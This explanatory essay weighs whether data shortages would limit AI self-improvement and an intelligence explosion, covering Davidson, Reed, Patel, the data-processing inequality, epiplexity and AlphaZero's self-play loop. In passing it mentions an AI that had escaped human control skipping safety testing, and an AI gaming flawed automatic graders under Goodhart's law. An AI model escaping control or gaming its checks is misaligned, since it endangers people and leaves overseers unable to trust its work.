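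This is a good argument for agents that never stop learning, but a weaker one against closed loops, because in these experiments the agents' own behaviour produced the changes they had to adapt to. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) goes further and calls for a simulator in which a larger agent always does better and the best agent of any fixed size never stops learning. It illustrates this with a simple prediction environment. So a computer can apparently supply an endless stream of things to learn, but Sutton's objection to synthetic data is mostly about whether any of them are true outside the computer.

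Sutton wants AI to learn from experience, by which he means contact with the thing the agent is trying to learn about. A simulator can give an AI plenty of experience in a looser sense, but he told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data is "just a big mistake", because the program that generates it will get things wrong. His examples were the wear in a robot's motors and what other people are thinking.

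In the same interview, Javed objected that synthetic data still depends on people. He asked who would decide what data to make if every engineer at the big AI companies went on holiday. He imagined a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To generate useful training data for it, a company would first have to hire experts who understood how such a drone should fly. When an interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and kept correcting them when the cars behaved differently on real roads.

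Javed's objection would be much weaker if an AI could do the engineers' job, as people who expect a software intelligence explosion predict it will. Javed accepts simulation, but he thinks agents should build their simulators from their own experience, because they can then correct a mistake as soon as it conflicts with what they observe in the world. Automating the engineers' job would therefore remove the need for human experts, but the agents would still need experience on real roads. Sutton exempts games and mathematics, where the rules are known and a program can plan with them directly.

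The hypothesis is also about optimal behavior in a big world, which is a very high standard. A superintelligence only needs to do much better than people, who are also small relative to the world and have to approximate.

### What an ideal reasoner could do with fixed data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tries to work out how far a system could improve by changing only itself. He starts from a model in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which treats the growth of intelligence *I* as

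d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

*O* is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent system contributes more effort, so that *O* = α*I* + β, while *R* stays constant, then intelligence, *I*, grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the system finds the easy improvements first, the growth rate levels off at a constant, and the system keeps improving without an intelligence explosion.

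So the shape of the curve depends on *R*, and Benthall estimates it for one ability, prediction. He assumes that becoming more intelligent in any domain includes predicting it better, and that an ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule,

P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) P(*H*) / P(*D*).

Here P(*H*) is the prior, the probability the predictor gives a hypothesis before seeing any data. P(*D*|*H*) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(*H*|*D*) is the probability the predictor should give the hypothesis after seeing the data.

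A predictor of this kind can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could have a better prior, but Benthall argues that it can't choose one intelligently, because the prior is by definition the set of probabilities it assigns before it learns from data. It can also get better data, and this kind of improvement has no upper limit. But it can't get better data alone, because it has to interact with whatever the data is about.

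Comparing two hypotheses shows why the data matters so much. Dividing one version of Bayes' rule by the other gives

P(*H*₁|*D*) / P(*H*₂|*D*) = [P(*D*|*H*₁) / P(*D*|*H*₂)] × [P(*H*₁) / P(*H*₂)].

When the existing data fits both hypotheses equally well, as the webcam video of the apple fits both Newton's theory and general relativity, the first ratio on the right is 1 and more computation makes no difference. Settling a question can take a lot of data even when the data is informative. Suppose half of patients recover without a drug, and the drug might raise this to 51%. If it does, even an ideal reasoner comparing only those two possibilities would need results from about 15,000 treated patients, on average, before the evidence favoured the right answer by 20 to 1.

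Intelligence still helps a lot, because a smarter researcher might find something better to measure, such as a chemical in the blood that responds to the drug in every patient. A few dozen patients might then be enough. Benthall's model takes the quality of the data as given and leaves out the skill of choosing it, though he does distinguish better data from more data.

Benthall also treats the prior too strictly. Gwern, a writer on AI, notes that neural networks trained on many tasks acquire informative priors and then learn new tasks from much less data. Benthall could answer, correctly, that those priors came from earlier data. But this still means a system can reuse old data to learn faster about something new, which for practical purposes improves its prior.

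The limits on accuracy and speed also don't show how far today's systems are from reaching them. A simple method of sorting a million items takes about a trillion steps, while a good one takes about 20 million, a 50,000-fold improvement on the same hardware. If current learning methods are as wasteful as the simple sort, a system could improve enormously before reaching Benthall's limits. The model fits mathematics especially badly, because an ideal Bayesian already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Under this model, proving a famous conjecture only makes up for a shortage of computation, though mathematicians would call the proof new knowledge.

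Benthall says that his argument isn't decisive, and that estimating how hard it is to collect data requires a model of the environment. But his argument still supports a narrower claim, that self-modification alone won't answer a question that depends on facts the existing data doesn't settle. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a philosophy paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, also argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

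### When mistakes are expensive

Even a system that can interact with the world may have to learn from it slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a self-driving car can't learn from millions of failures the way a game-playing program can, because crashes hurt people. Its developers have to start with a few cars in easy conditions, learn from what happens, and expand only when the cars are safe enough. The same is true of medicine and other work where mistakes can do serious harm, so each round of learning has to wait until people trust the results of the one before.

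The rounds get longer because the better a system gets, the more experience it takes to confirm the next improvement. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is about *e*^(−*np*). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, its developers therefore need about 3/*p* trials with no failures. Showing that a machine fails less than once in a million operations takes about three million operations without a failure, and showing that it is ten times safer takes thirty million.

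Developers can shorten this by running many machines at once and by studying near misses, which are much more common than accidents. A system could also practise where mistakes do little harm. For example, a program that crashes on a test computer hurts no one, which is one reason AI has improved so quickly at programming. The argument also holds only if someone insists on safety. A reckless company, or an AI that had escaped human control, could skip the careful rounds and learn faster while putting other people at risk. Caution is therefore a weaker limit than missing data, because people can choose to abandon it.

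### The bootstrap fallacy

The oldest argument against unlimited self-improvement is that researchers have tried it, and their programs kept stalling. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many researchers had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". The best-known examples are AM and Eurisko, programs that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s. AM started with some basic mathematical concepts and rules of thumb for combining and judging them, and arrived at ideas such as prime numbers. Eurisko could also modify its own rules of thumb. Both made impressive progress at first and then stalled.

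Hall explains this as a problem of search. Each new concept gives the program more material to build with, but also enlarges the space it has to search. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 possible pairs, and with 1,000 there are nearly half a million. Unless the program gets better at predicting which combinations are worthwhile, it spends more and more of its time on useless ones. Hall found the same limit in genetic programming, a form of simulated evolution that produces computer programs.

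A related argument is that every learner needs a bias towards some explanations over others, or it could never generalise from a few examples. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a weak one makes it too slow for sizeable problems. This seems to rule out a learner that is both efficient and fully general.

Hall doesn't think these arguments succeed. Evolution faced the same growing search space, so by this reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life, but it didn't. Individual scientists are biased and often stubborn, yet science as a whole keeps finding new ways of thinking because different people try different biases and some of those biases fit the world. Hall concludes that the failed programs were below the level of ability at which improvement can continue indefinitely. A community of AIs, each as capable as a research scientist, might be above it.

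Some of Hall's evidence is out of date. He expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, and automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of the field. Language models have since become capable programmers, and they can guide a search with a broad sense of which ideas are likely to be worth trying, which AM lacked. The fact that AM stalled is therefore now weak evidence about what a modern system would do.

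His two examples of unlimited improvement are good evidence that a process can keep building on its own results. But neither was a closed loop, because organisms and scientific theories both had to survive tests against the real world. Mathematics is the main exception, because mathematicians have kept making discoveries for centuries with little more than proof to check them.

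## The case that a better learning algorithm would need little new data

The sceptics have good reasons to think that a system needs some observations of the world to get past human knowledge, but those reasons don't show how many. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects the number to be small. In an essay Forethought published in September 2026, he accepts that today's AI systems need enormous amounts of data, and that collecting millions of worked examples for every job in the economy would take years or decades. He expects AI systems instead to become superhuman at AI research first, inside a data centre, and then to design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, so that a few months of recordings of people at work would be enough.

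Davidson thinks data shortages could significantly delay the first part of this story, in which companies keep scaling up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. He would be surprised if shortages more than doubled the length of the software intelligence explosion that follows. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion's end.

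Davidson dates the start of the explosion to "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The two together would achieve much more than either alone, because they are good at different things. He guesses that the company would then have ten times as much cognitive work going into research. If about half of research progress comes from cognitive work and the rest from computation, software progress would speed up by about √10, or roughly threefold.

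He isn't worried about having too little data, because software progress means getting the same abilities from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. He takes problems with the data's quality and coverage more seriously.

### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best training data that a company could easily get from human experts or from things they have built. Such data might include a recording of an expert designing an experiment step by step, or an exercise that has the AI rebuild a complicated piece of existing software. Developers have so far improved their data by moving closer to this ceiling, first by filtering out the worst web pages and then by hiring experts to write demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial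 models as training data.

To go above the ceiling, an AI must produce better examples than any it has seen, which it might do by thinking about each one for a long time. Developers could then train the next model to give answers of that quality quickly, and repeat the process. This takes a lot of computation, which is scarce in an intelligence explosion where hardware hardly grows.

Data can still improve above the ceiling, because people can already set problems they can't solve but whose answers they can check. When a model solves one, its solution is better than any human demonstration. Davidson therefore expects progress to slow only once, as AI passes the ceiling, and not to stop. He adds that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, so if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

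The size of the slowdown depends on how much past software progress came from improvements in data. Davidson acknowledges that a large fraction may have, in which case forecasts that extrapolate the trend, including his own, were too aggressive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites one group that found that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of their data, and Beren Millidge, who argues that most of it consists of better data.

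### The paradigm tax

Davidson also worries that an AI would have too little material about its own inventions to learn from. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of them, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers to programmers' questions and pieces of code, rather than from the paper that introduced it. When an AI invents a replacement, none of this material will exist, and a handful of AI-written papers won't be enough for a model that needs thousands of varied examples. So an AI might be worse than human researchers at working with techniques it invented, even if it matches them on the ones it inherited.

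A company could address this "paradigm tax" by having its AIs write a lot of varied material about each new technique. That takes computation, and models often learn less well from synthetic data than from human writing. The company could instead avoid unfamiliar techniques, but it would then miss some good ones. Davidson thinks the tax disappears once models can master a technique from a few documents. AI would then have an advantage over people, because thousands of copies could practise a new technique at once and share what they learned.

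A commenter on Forethought's newsletter raised a harder problem. Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and in a fast-moving field they have to develop it from few examples. If AI needs humanlike sample efficiency to do this, it can't rely on an explosion to provide that efficiency. Davidson partly answers this in a footnote, arguing that at parity people would still do the parts of research that have little data, and that AIs working alone could get by with constant testing. This is plausible, but human researchers would then set the pace of those parts until the AIs found a better way to learn.

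### A constant handicap and a growing one

Davidson argues that neither problem would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. In his example, an AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a data bottleneck, the steps might take six months and 1.5 months, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

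The argument is easier to test with a longer series. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. However many steps there are, the total never exceeds

12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

If a shortage of data makes every step take 50% longer, the first step takes 18 months and the total time approaches 18 / 0.3 = 60 months. Each step still takes 0.7 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates as before. But this holds only if the shortage slows every step by the same factor. If that factor grows by half at each step, each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the last, and progress slows down.

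| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Limit of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 40 months |
| Always 50% longer | 18 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 60 months |
| Multiplier starts at 1.5, grows 20% a step | 18 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 112.5 months |
| Multiplier starts at 1.5, grows 50% a step | 18 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 21.9 | None |

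Acceleration ends when the handicap grows by more than about 43% a step, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43. Slower growth also matters a lot. At 20% a step, progress still accelerates, but the limit is more than nine years.

Davidson expects a constant handicap because no step above the ceiling can draw on human expertise, so no step loses more than another. This argument accounts for the loss of human expertise but not for the work needed to replace it. That work could grow from step to step if each level of ability requires problems that take longer to write and much longer to check, or it could shrink because each step produces a better learner. Davidson also considers a model in which data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. The current trend would then already include the slowdown, and progress would speed up after the ceiling. Nobody has measured which of these is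 right.

A fixed delay, by contrast, would limit how fast progress could become. Suppose every step also includes three months of waiting for real data, which better software can't shorten. The first three steps take 15, 11.4 and 8.9 months, and later ones approach three months. Progress accelerates at first and then levels off at about four steps a year.

Davidson himself thinks that limited computation could block the explosion. Some software advances work well only in models trained with more computation and data, so progress might be half as fast if training computation stopped growing. This would halve *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when researchers double their total effort. In a simple model where AIs do the research and each step doubles software efficiency, each step takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. Halving *r* from 2 to 1 would raise this ratio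 from about 0.71, close to the ratio in the example above, to 1, so progress would no longer accelerate.

### Do learning algorithms transfer?

An intelligence explosion in a data centre would develop its learning methods on digital tasks, many of them simulated. Davidson argues that these methods could still work elsewhere, because learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained to play chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning algorithm. Engineers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. People do string theory with brains that evolved on the savannah.

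The brain, transformers and AlphaZero all work in new domains, but only the brain shows that an algorithm can learn a new domain from little data. Transformers that control robots still need enormous numbers of demonstrations. AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed, so it never had to learn from scarce data. An inductive bias that makes a learner fast at code, where errors show up immediately, might not help it manage a hospital.

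Davidson suggests that a company could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and the computer systems of a government department. The company would keep only the methods that transferred to the new tasks. A few of the tests would be physical, so the plan requires some access to the real world. Humans can do string theory even though evolution never selected for it, so a company that does select for transfer should do better. This seems the strongest part of his case, because the company would find out early if a method didn't transfer.

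### How much data people and models need

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, between 50,000 and a million times as many. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's first 16 years count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed thousands of times as much data.

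*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most comparisons of how much data people and neural networks need are unfair, because the person has years of relevant experience and the network starts with none. It cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a video game so that players could no longer recognise its ladders, monsters and keys. People took over 20 minutes to finish the altered game, compared with under two for the original. Most of the changes barely affected a learning program that had never relied on those cues, though it was tested on a smaller game. The post also points out that a child hears words while seeing and touching what they refer to, and this sensory input may contain as much data as a large training set.

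The experiment shows how much people rely on what they already know, but it doesn't explain how they learned it from so little data. Patel notes that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so rich sensory data can't be the whole explanation. Gwern makes the same point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He also considers whether children learn faster because they choose what to explore. In theory, this could account for the entire gap, but what children choose to look at doesn't seem especially informative.

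Evolution may have supplied some of the knowledge. But the human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel concludes that evolution probably produced good rules for learning, and that most of the learning happens within each lifetime. If so, this supports Davidson's argument, because it means an efficient learning algorithm exists and its description is fairly short.

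Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about AI, replied under the LessWrong post with a fairer comparison, in which an existing algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no known algorithm would learn to drive this way, because companies would otherwise have taken this much easier route. The post's author gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method could learn to drive with about two years of varied driving experience. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computers.

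Bigger models do learn more from each token, but Patel shows that size alone can't close the gap. A 2022 DeepMind paper on a model called Chinchilla described a model's prediction error as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation in the best way between size and data, the term for size is β/α, or about 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. It would therefore need fewer tokens by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. Either figure is tiny beside a gap of 50,000 or more.

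The formula describes one way of training, and researchers have begun to adapt training to conditions where text is scarce and computation is plentiful. One method is to train several models on the same text and average their predictions, so that their errors partly cancel out. Repeatedly training a single model on the same text eventually makes it worse, but *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that results kept improving as more computation went into such ensembles. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also investigates how to train one smaller model, which would need less computation to run, to imitate the whole ensemble.

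These methods save data by using more computation, and according to the LessWrong post, most ways to match people's data efficiency probably would too. That helps a company with many chips and little new text, but makes an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware less likely. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a humanlike AI, in which case a data centre would have far more computation than the new algorithm needed.

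Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency, and has more confidence in learning within a model's working memory. A chatbot can already pick up a pattern from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its parameters. To learn a profession this way, it would need to keep notes far richer than written words. Davidson also hopes that an AI could turn a little real data into a lot of practice. EfficientZero, for example, learns a model of a game and plans inside it. Byrnes objects that simulated practice still counts when comparing AI with the brain. Even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games and simulated 40 million, he says, he would care about the 40 million. But the 100 matters more for whether AI has to wait for new real-world data, as long as the simulated games follow the real rules.

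### A thousand people for four months

Even a very efficient learner would need some data from each job. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear head cameras, giving an AI 300 years' worth of experience within four months. That figure is right if it means years of employment, since 1,000 people working for four months adds up to 333 years, or about 700,000 hours of recording at 40 hours a week.

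At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, that would come to about 1.4 billion words. This is seven times what a person takes in by adulthood, but well under a thousandth of a leading model's training set. Patel says millions of hours of robot demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. So the plan depends on having the better learning algorithm first.

The 300 years would also consist of 1,000 pieces, none longer than four months. A recording of shop managers from February to May would miss the Christmas season and wouldn't show whether an order placed in April had turned out to be a mistake by November. Davidson accepts that the AI would have to learn skills specific to one position by shadowing the person doing the job.

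He is more worried that companies will refuse to share what they know. An AI company could offer more than a firm's expected future profits, because the data would be worth more to the whole economy than to the firm. But one of his examples shows why this might fail. The sandwich industry has three companies, one selling bread, one butter and one cheese, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third would take $4 of that because it controlled the one scarce ingredient. The two sellers would be left with $1 between them, down from $2. Even when all three sell, at least one gets no more than $3, and it could get $4 by refusing while the other two sold.

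Davidson thinks exclusive deals are a better solution. An AI company would train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use the model. Learning would be slower than if firms pooled their data, and staff might resist training their replacements. He still expects firms that hold out to give in once a competitor has adopted AI.

### Practice that no one has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published the fullest objection to this view, *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), four months before Davidson's essay. He argues that AIs become good at what they get to practise, and that most fields lack the data they would need for practice. Where that data doesn't exist, even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency would not help.

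People have written plenty about most jobs but have rarely recorded the steps of doing them. Reed compares training a language model on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which can write persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Programming is different because the text is the work, and programmers have left an enormous amount of it online. Reed asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and thinks AI is in that position for most other work.

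Davidson's essay doesn't mention Reed, but the 1,000 recorded workers it describes would produce the kind of data that Reed says is missing. Reed would reply that people still have to collect it in the world. He told Transformer, for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and explained their job, an AI would need months of recordings to begin. He expects the first round to fail, and such delays to add several years to the process. Both men expect AI to need data from people at work, but they disagree about whether collecting it would take one quick round or many slow ones.

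Reed also doubts that AIs in a data centre could recognise a better learning algorithm. He says the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. An AI that judged itself by such tests would run into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Davidson's tests on unfamiliar tasks reduce the danger, because a method that exploits the flaws in one test should fail on a very different one. But they can't detect a flaw that all the digital tests share, such as leaving out customers who change their minds.

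Reed is probably too strict about practice. Some people do well as president of a country without having held the job before, using skills they learned elsewhere. But they built those skills over decades of dealing with other people, experience that an AI trained only on digital tasks wouldn't have.

He thinks some data can't exist before a product reaches the market, because customers show what they want only by buying or refusing it. No simulator can supply preferences that nobody has yet formed or revealed. His one alternative to selling AI across the economy is for an AI company to build its own factories and record its own workers, which would also be slow and expensive.

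### Experts who make the exercises

Patel's objection is about how models become good at a skill. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one, so companies first train it on demonstrations by experts. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of these demonstrations. Recruiters advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and for dozens of other specialists. A model also attempts each textbook exercise hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do it once or twice.

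He also cites Epoch AI's finding that openly available models are only about four months behind the best commercial ones as evidence that data drives progress. A rival can train on another model's answers, but can't learn its secret training methods from them. If those methods mattered most, he argues, catching up would be harder. But rivals might find similar methods themselves, so the short delay is weak evidence at best.

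Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of experts severely limits this work. His company is making exercises that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. It needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there are few of them. He says companies that rush will "just produce slop", and that recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods.

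Davidson agrees that much of this is true today, and it is one reason he thinks data could delay the automation of AI research. Once AIs can do that research, he expects them to take over the experts' role. They would write the demonstrations, tests and exercises for their own work, and would see what was going wrong by attempting the real task. Human experts could still help early in the intelligence explosion. "The market economy will find a way," he told Transformer, which reports that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

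This is a good reply for AI research, where a company can see whether its new model trains faster, but it is less convincing for fields in which the company has no operations of its own. Patel acknowledges that inefficient training can still be worth the money, because a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of conversations. He leaves open whether AIs that learn so inefficiently could discover how to learn like people, and Davidson's argument depends on their doing so.

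### Is AI research already sustaining itself?

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that AI doing AI research could improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, though the evidence was thin. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) attributes experts' disagreement to a lack of strong data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that new data may not settle the debate, because each side interprets data using its own assumptions about how research works.

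AI systems have become more useful to researchers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI could complete tasks that take a person about 30 seconds in 2022, and tasks that take about 12 hours by early 2026. Many of an AI researcher's tasks take only a few hours. But a feedback loop is self-sustaining only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce the next one faster, without more people or chips.

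Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and his co-authors worked out what this would require. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better algorithms) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, which gives a return of about 1. They estimate the third number at about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. At that value, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about seven points. The second number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity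 by at least about 15%.

The best available estimate is lower, at about 9% a point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic staff later reported that a more recent model made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

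Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% a point. But the threshold is uncertain too. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. In that case, if research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which a true fourfold gain would exceed. However, OpenAI says the share of its research computing used by internal coding AIs grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than before, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. The calculation suggests that AI research wasn't sustaining its own acceleration over this period, but these uncertainties make that conclusion tentative.

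The gain per point also seems to be rising. Anthropic compared its models' choices in research decisions with those of its staff. Models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. However, AIs that optimise algorithms may quickly use up the easy improvements, and many improvements may work only with more computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration confined to what they call narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. AI could improve rapidly at designing AI but slowly at most other work for lack of data. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. Davidson also allows for such a period, but expects it to end quickly, once the AIs have found an algorithm that learns other work from little data. If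 they don't find one, AI could still improve more slowly, as better AI earns more money, which pays for more data to improve it further. That loop would depend on how fast customers adopt AI and agree to share what they know.

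## What a closed loop of self-made problems can teach

A system in a closed loop gets no new observations of the world, so it can learn only by computing on what it already has. A well-known theorem seems to rule out learning this way.

### Can computation add knowledge?

Let *W* be a fact about the world, such as how quickly a new alloy rusts. Let *X* be everything people have written, and let *Y* be whatever a computer makes out of *X* without looking at the world again. The theorem is the data-processing inequality,

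*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*).

*I*(*X*; *W*) is the mutual information between *X* and *W*, which measures how much learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *W*. Processing *X* can preserve or reduce this quantity, but never increase it. If everything written about the alloy is equally consistent with a life of ten years and a life of twenty, a model could generate a trillion tokens of essays and exercises about it and be no closer to knowing which is correct.

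*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard theories of information absurdly imply that AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying human games, learned almost nothing, even though it plays better than any person. In these theories, a program's output contains hardly more information than the program, and the rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning procedure both have short descriptions.

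They explain that the standard theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every position directly from the rules, so it would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games. Any real player has to do the computation, and knows more afterwards. Yilun Xu and colleagues made a similar argument in 2020 in a theory of "usable information", in which processing can increase the information that an observer with limited computing power can use.

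Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what such an observer can learn, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Suppose someone wants to compress a dataset *X* by writing a program that predicts it, then recording whatever the program fails to predict. Among all programs *P* that run within a time limit, the best is

*P** = arg min { |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)] }.

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. The epiplexity of the data is |*P**|, the amount of structure the observer must learn to predict the data well. For the best program, the second term measures what still looks random to the observer. A file of random digits has almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than guessing. A file that repeats "01" also has almost none, because a tiny program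 predicts it perfectly.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on simple simulations in which a row of 64 black and white cells changes over 48 steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under one rule the models soon predicted perfectly, and under another they made no progress. Under a third they kept improving as they trained, because the rule produces complicated patterns that are partly predictable. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the same computation can produce something worth learning, trivia or noise.

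It can also take a lot of computation to learn. In another test, the researchers hid some of the starting cells, and the model had to infer them as it went along. The training computation grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model were checking every possible combination. Ten hidden cells have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have over a billion.

The same reasoning weakens the claim that a model trained on human writing can at best match the writers. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model predicting the name on the last page has to deduce it from those clues, which is harder than anything the writer had to do.

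This is a good reply to the data-processing inequality for games, mathematics and much of programming, where the rules already determine the answers and the system only has to work them out. It doesn't help with the alloy, because although a better reasoner might learn more about rust from old measurements than anyone has so far, it could never extract more information from them than *I*(*X*; *W*).

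### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is still the clearest case of a closed loop that worked. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability *p* for each legal move and a number *v* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that predicts the result. The parameters start random, so at first both outputs are meaningless. The program then repeats four steps.

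1. **Search.** Before each move, it explores 800 continuations from the current position. At every point it follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *cp*√*N*/(1 + *n*). *Q* is the move's average result so far, *n* is how often the search has tried the move, *N* is how often it has visited the position, and *c* sets how much the program explores. The search therefore favours moves that have done well, that the network likes, or that it has hardly tried.
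2. **Play.** It chooses a move according to π, the share of the search that went to each move. It does this for both sides until the game ends, and the rules then give the result *z*, which is 1, 0 or −1.
3. **Train.** It adjusts the network's parameters to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one. The second pulls the network's first impression of each move towards the search's more considered choice.
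4. **Repeat.** The improved network plays the next games.

The loop can keep improving because even a weak network plays better when it searches ahead. The network learns to imitate this slightly stronger play, and once it has caught up, the next search is stronger again.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games of chess, according to DeepMind's 2018 paper in *Science*. A person playing one game an hour without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, winning 155 and losing six. Training with the same method took 12 hours and 24 million games for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and 13 days and 140 million games for Go. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the training games.

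Chess suits this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so a win inside the computer is a real win, as Lee pointed out. The final score is certain, so the network's mistakes don't build up indefinitely. If it overrates some kind of position, it will lose games from there, and training will correct the error. And since the program plays both sides, its opponent is always about as good as it is, so nobody has to supply harder problems as it improves.

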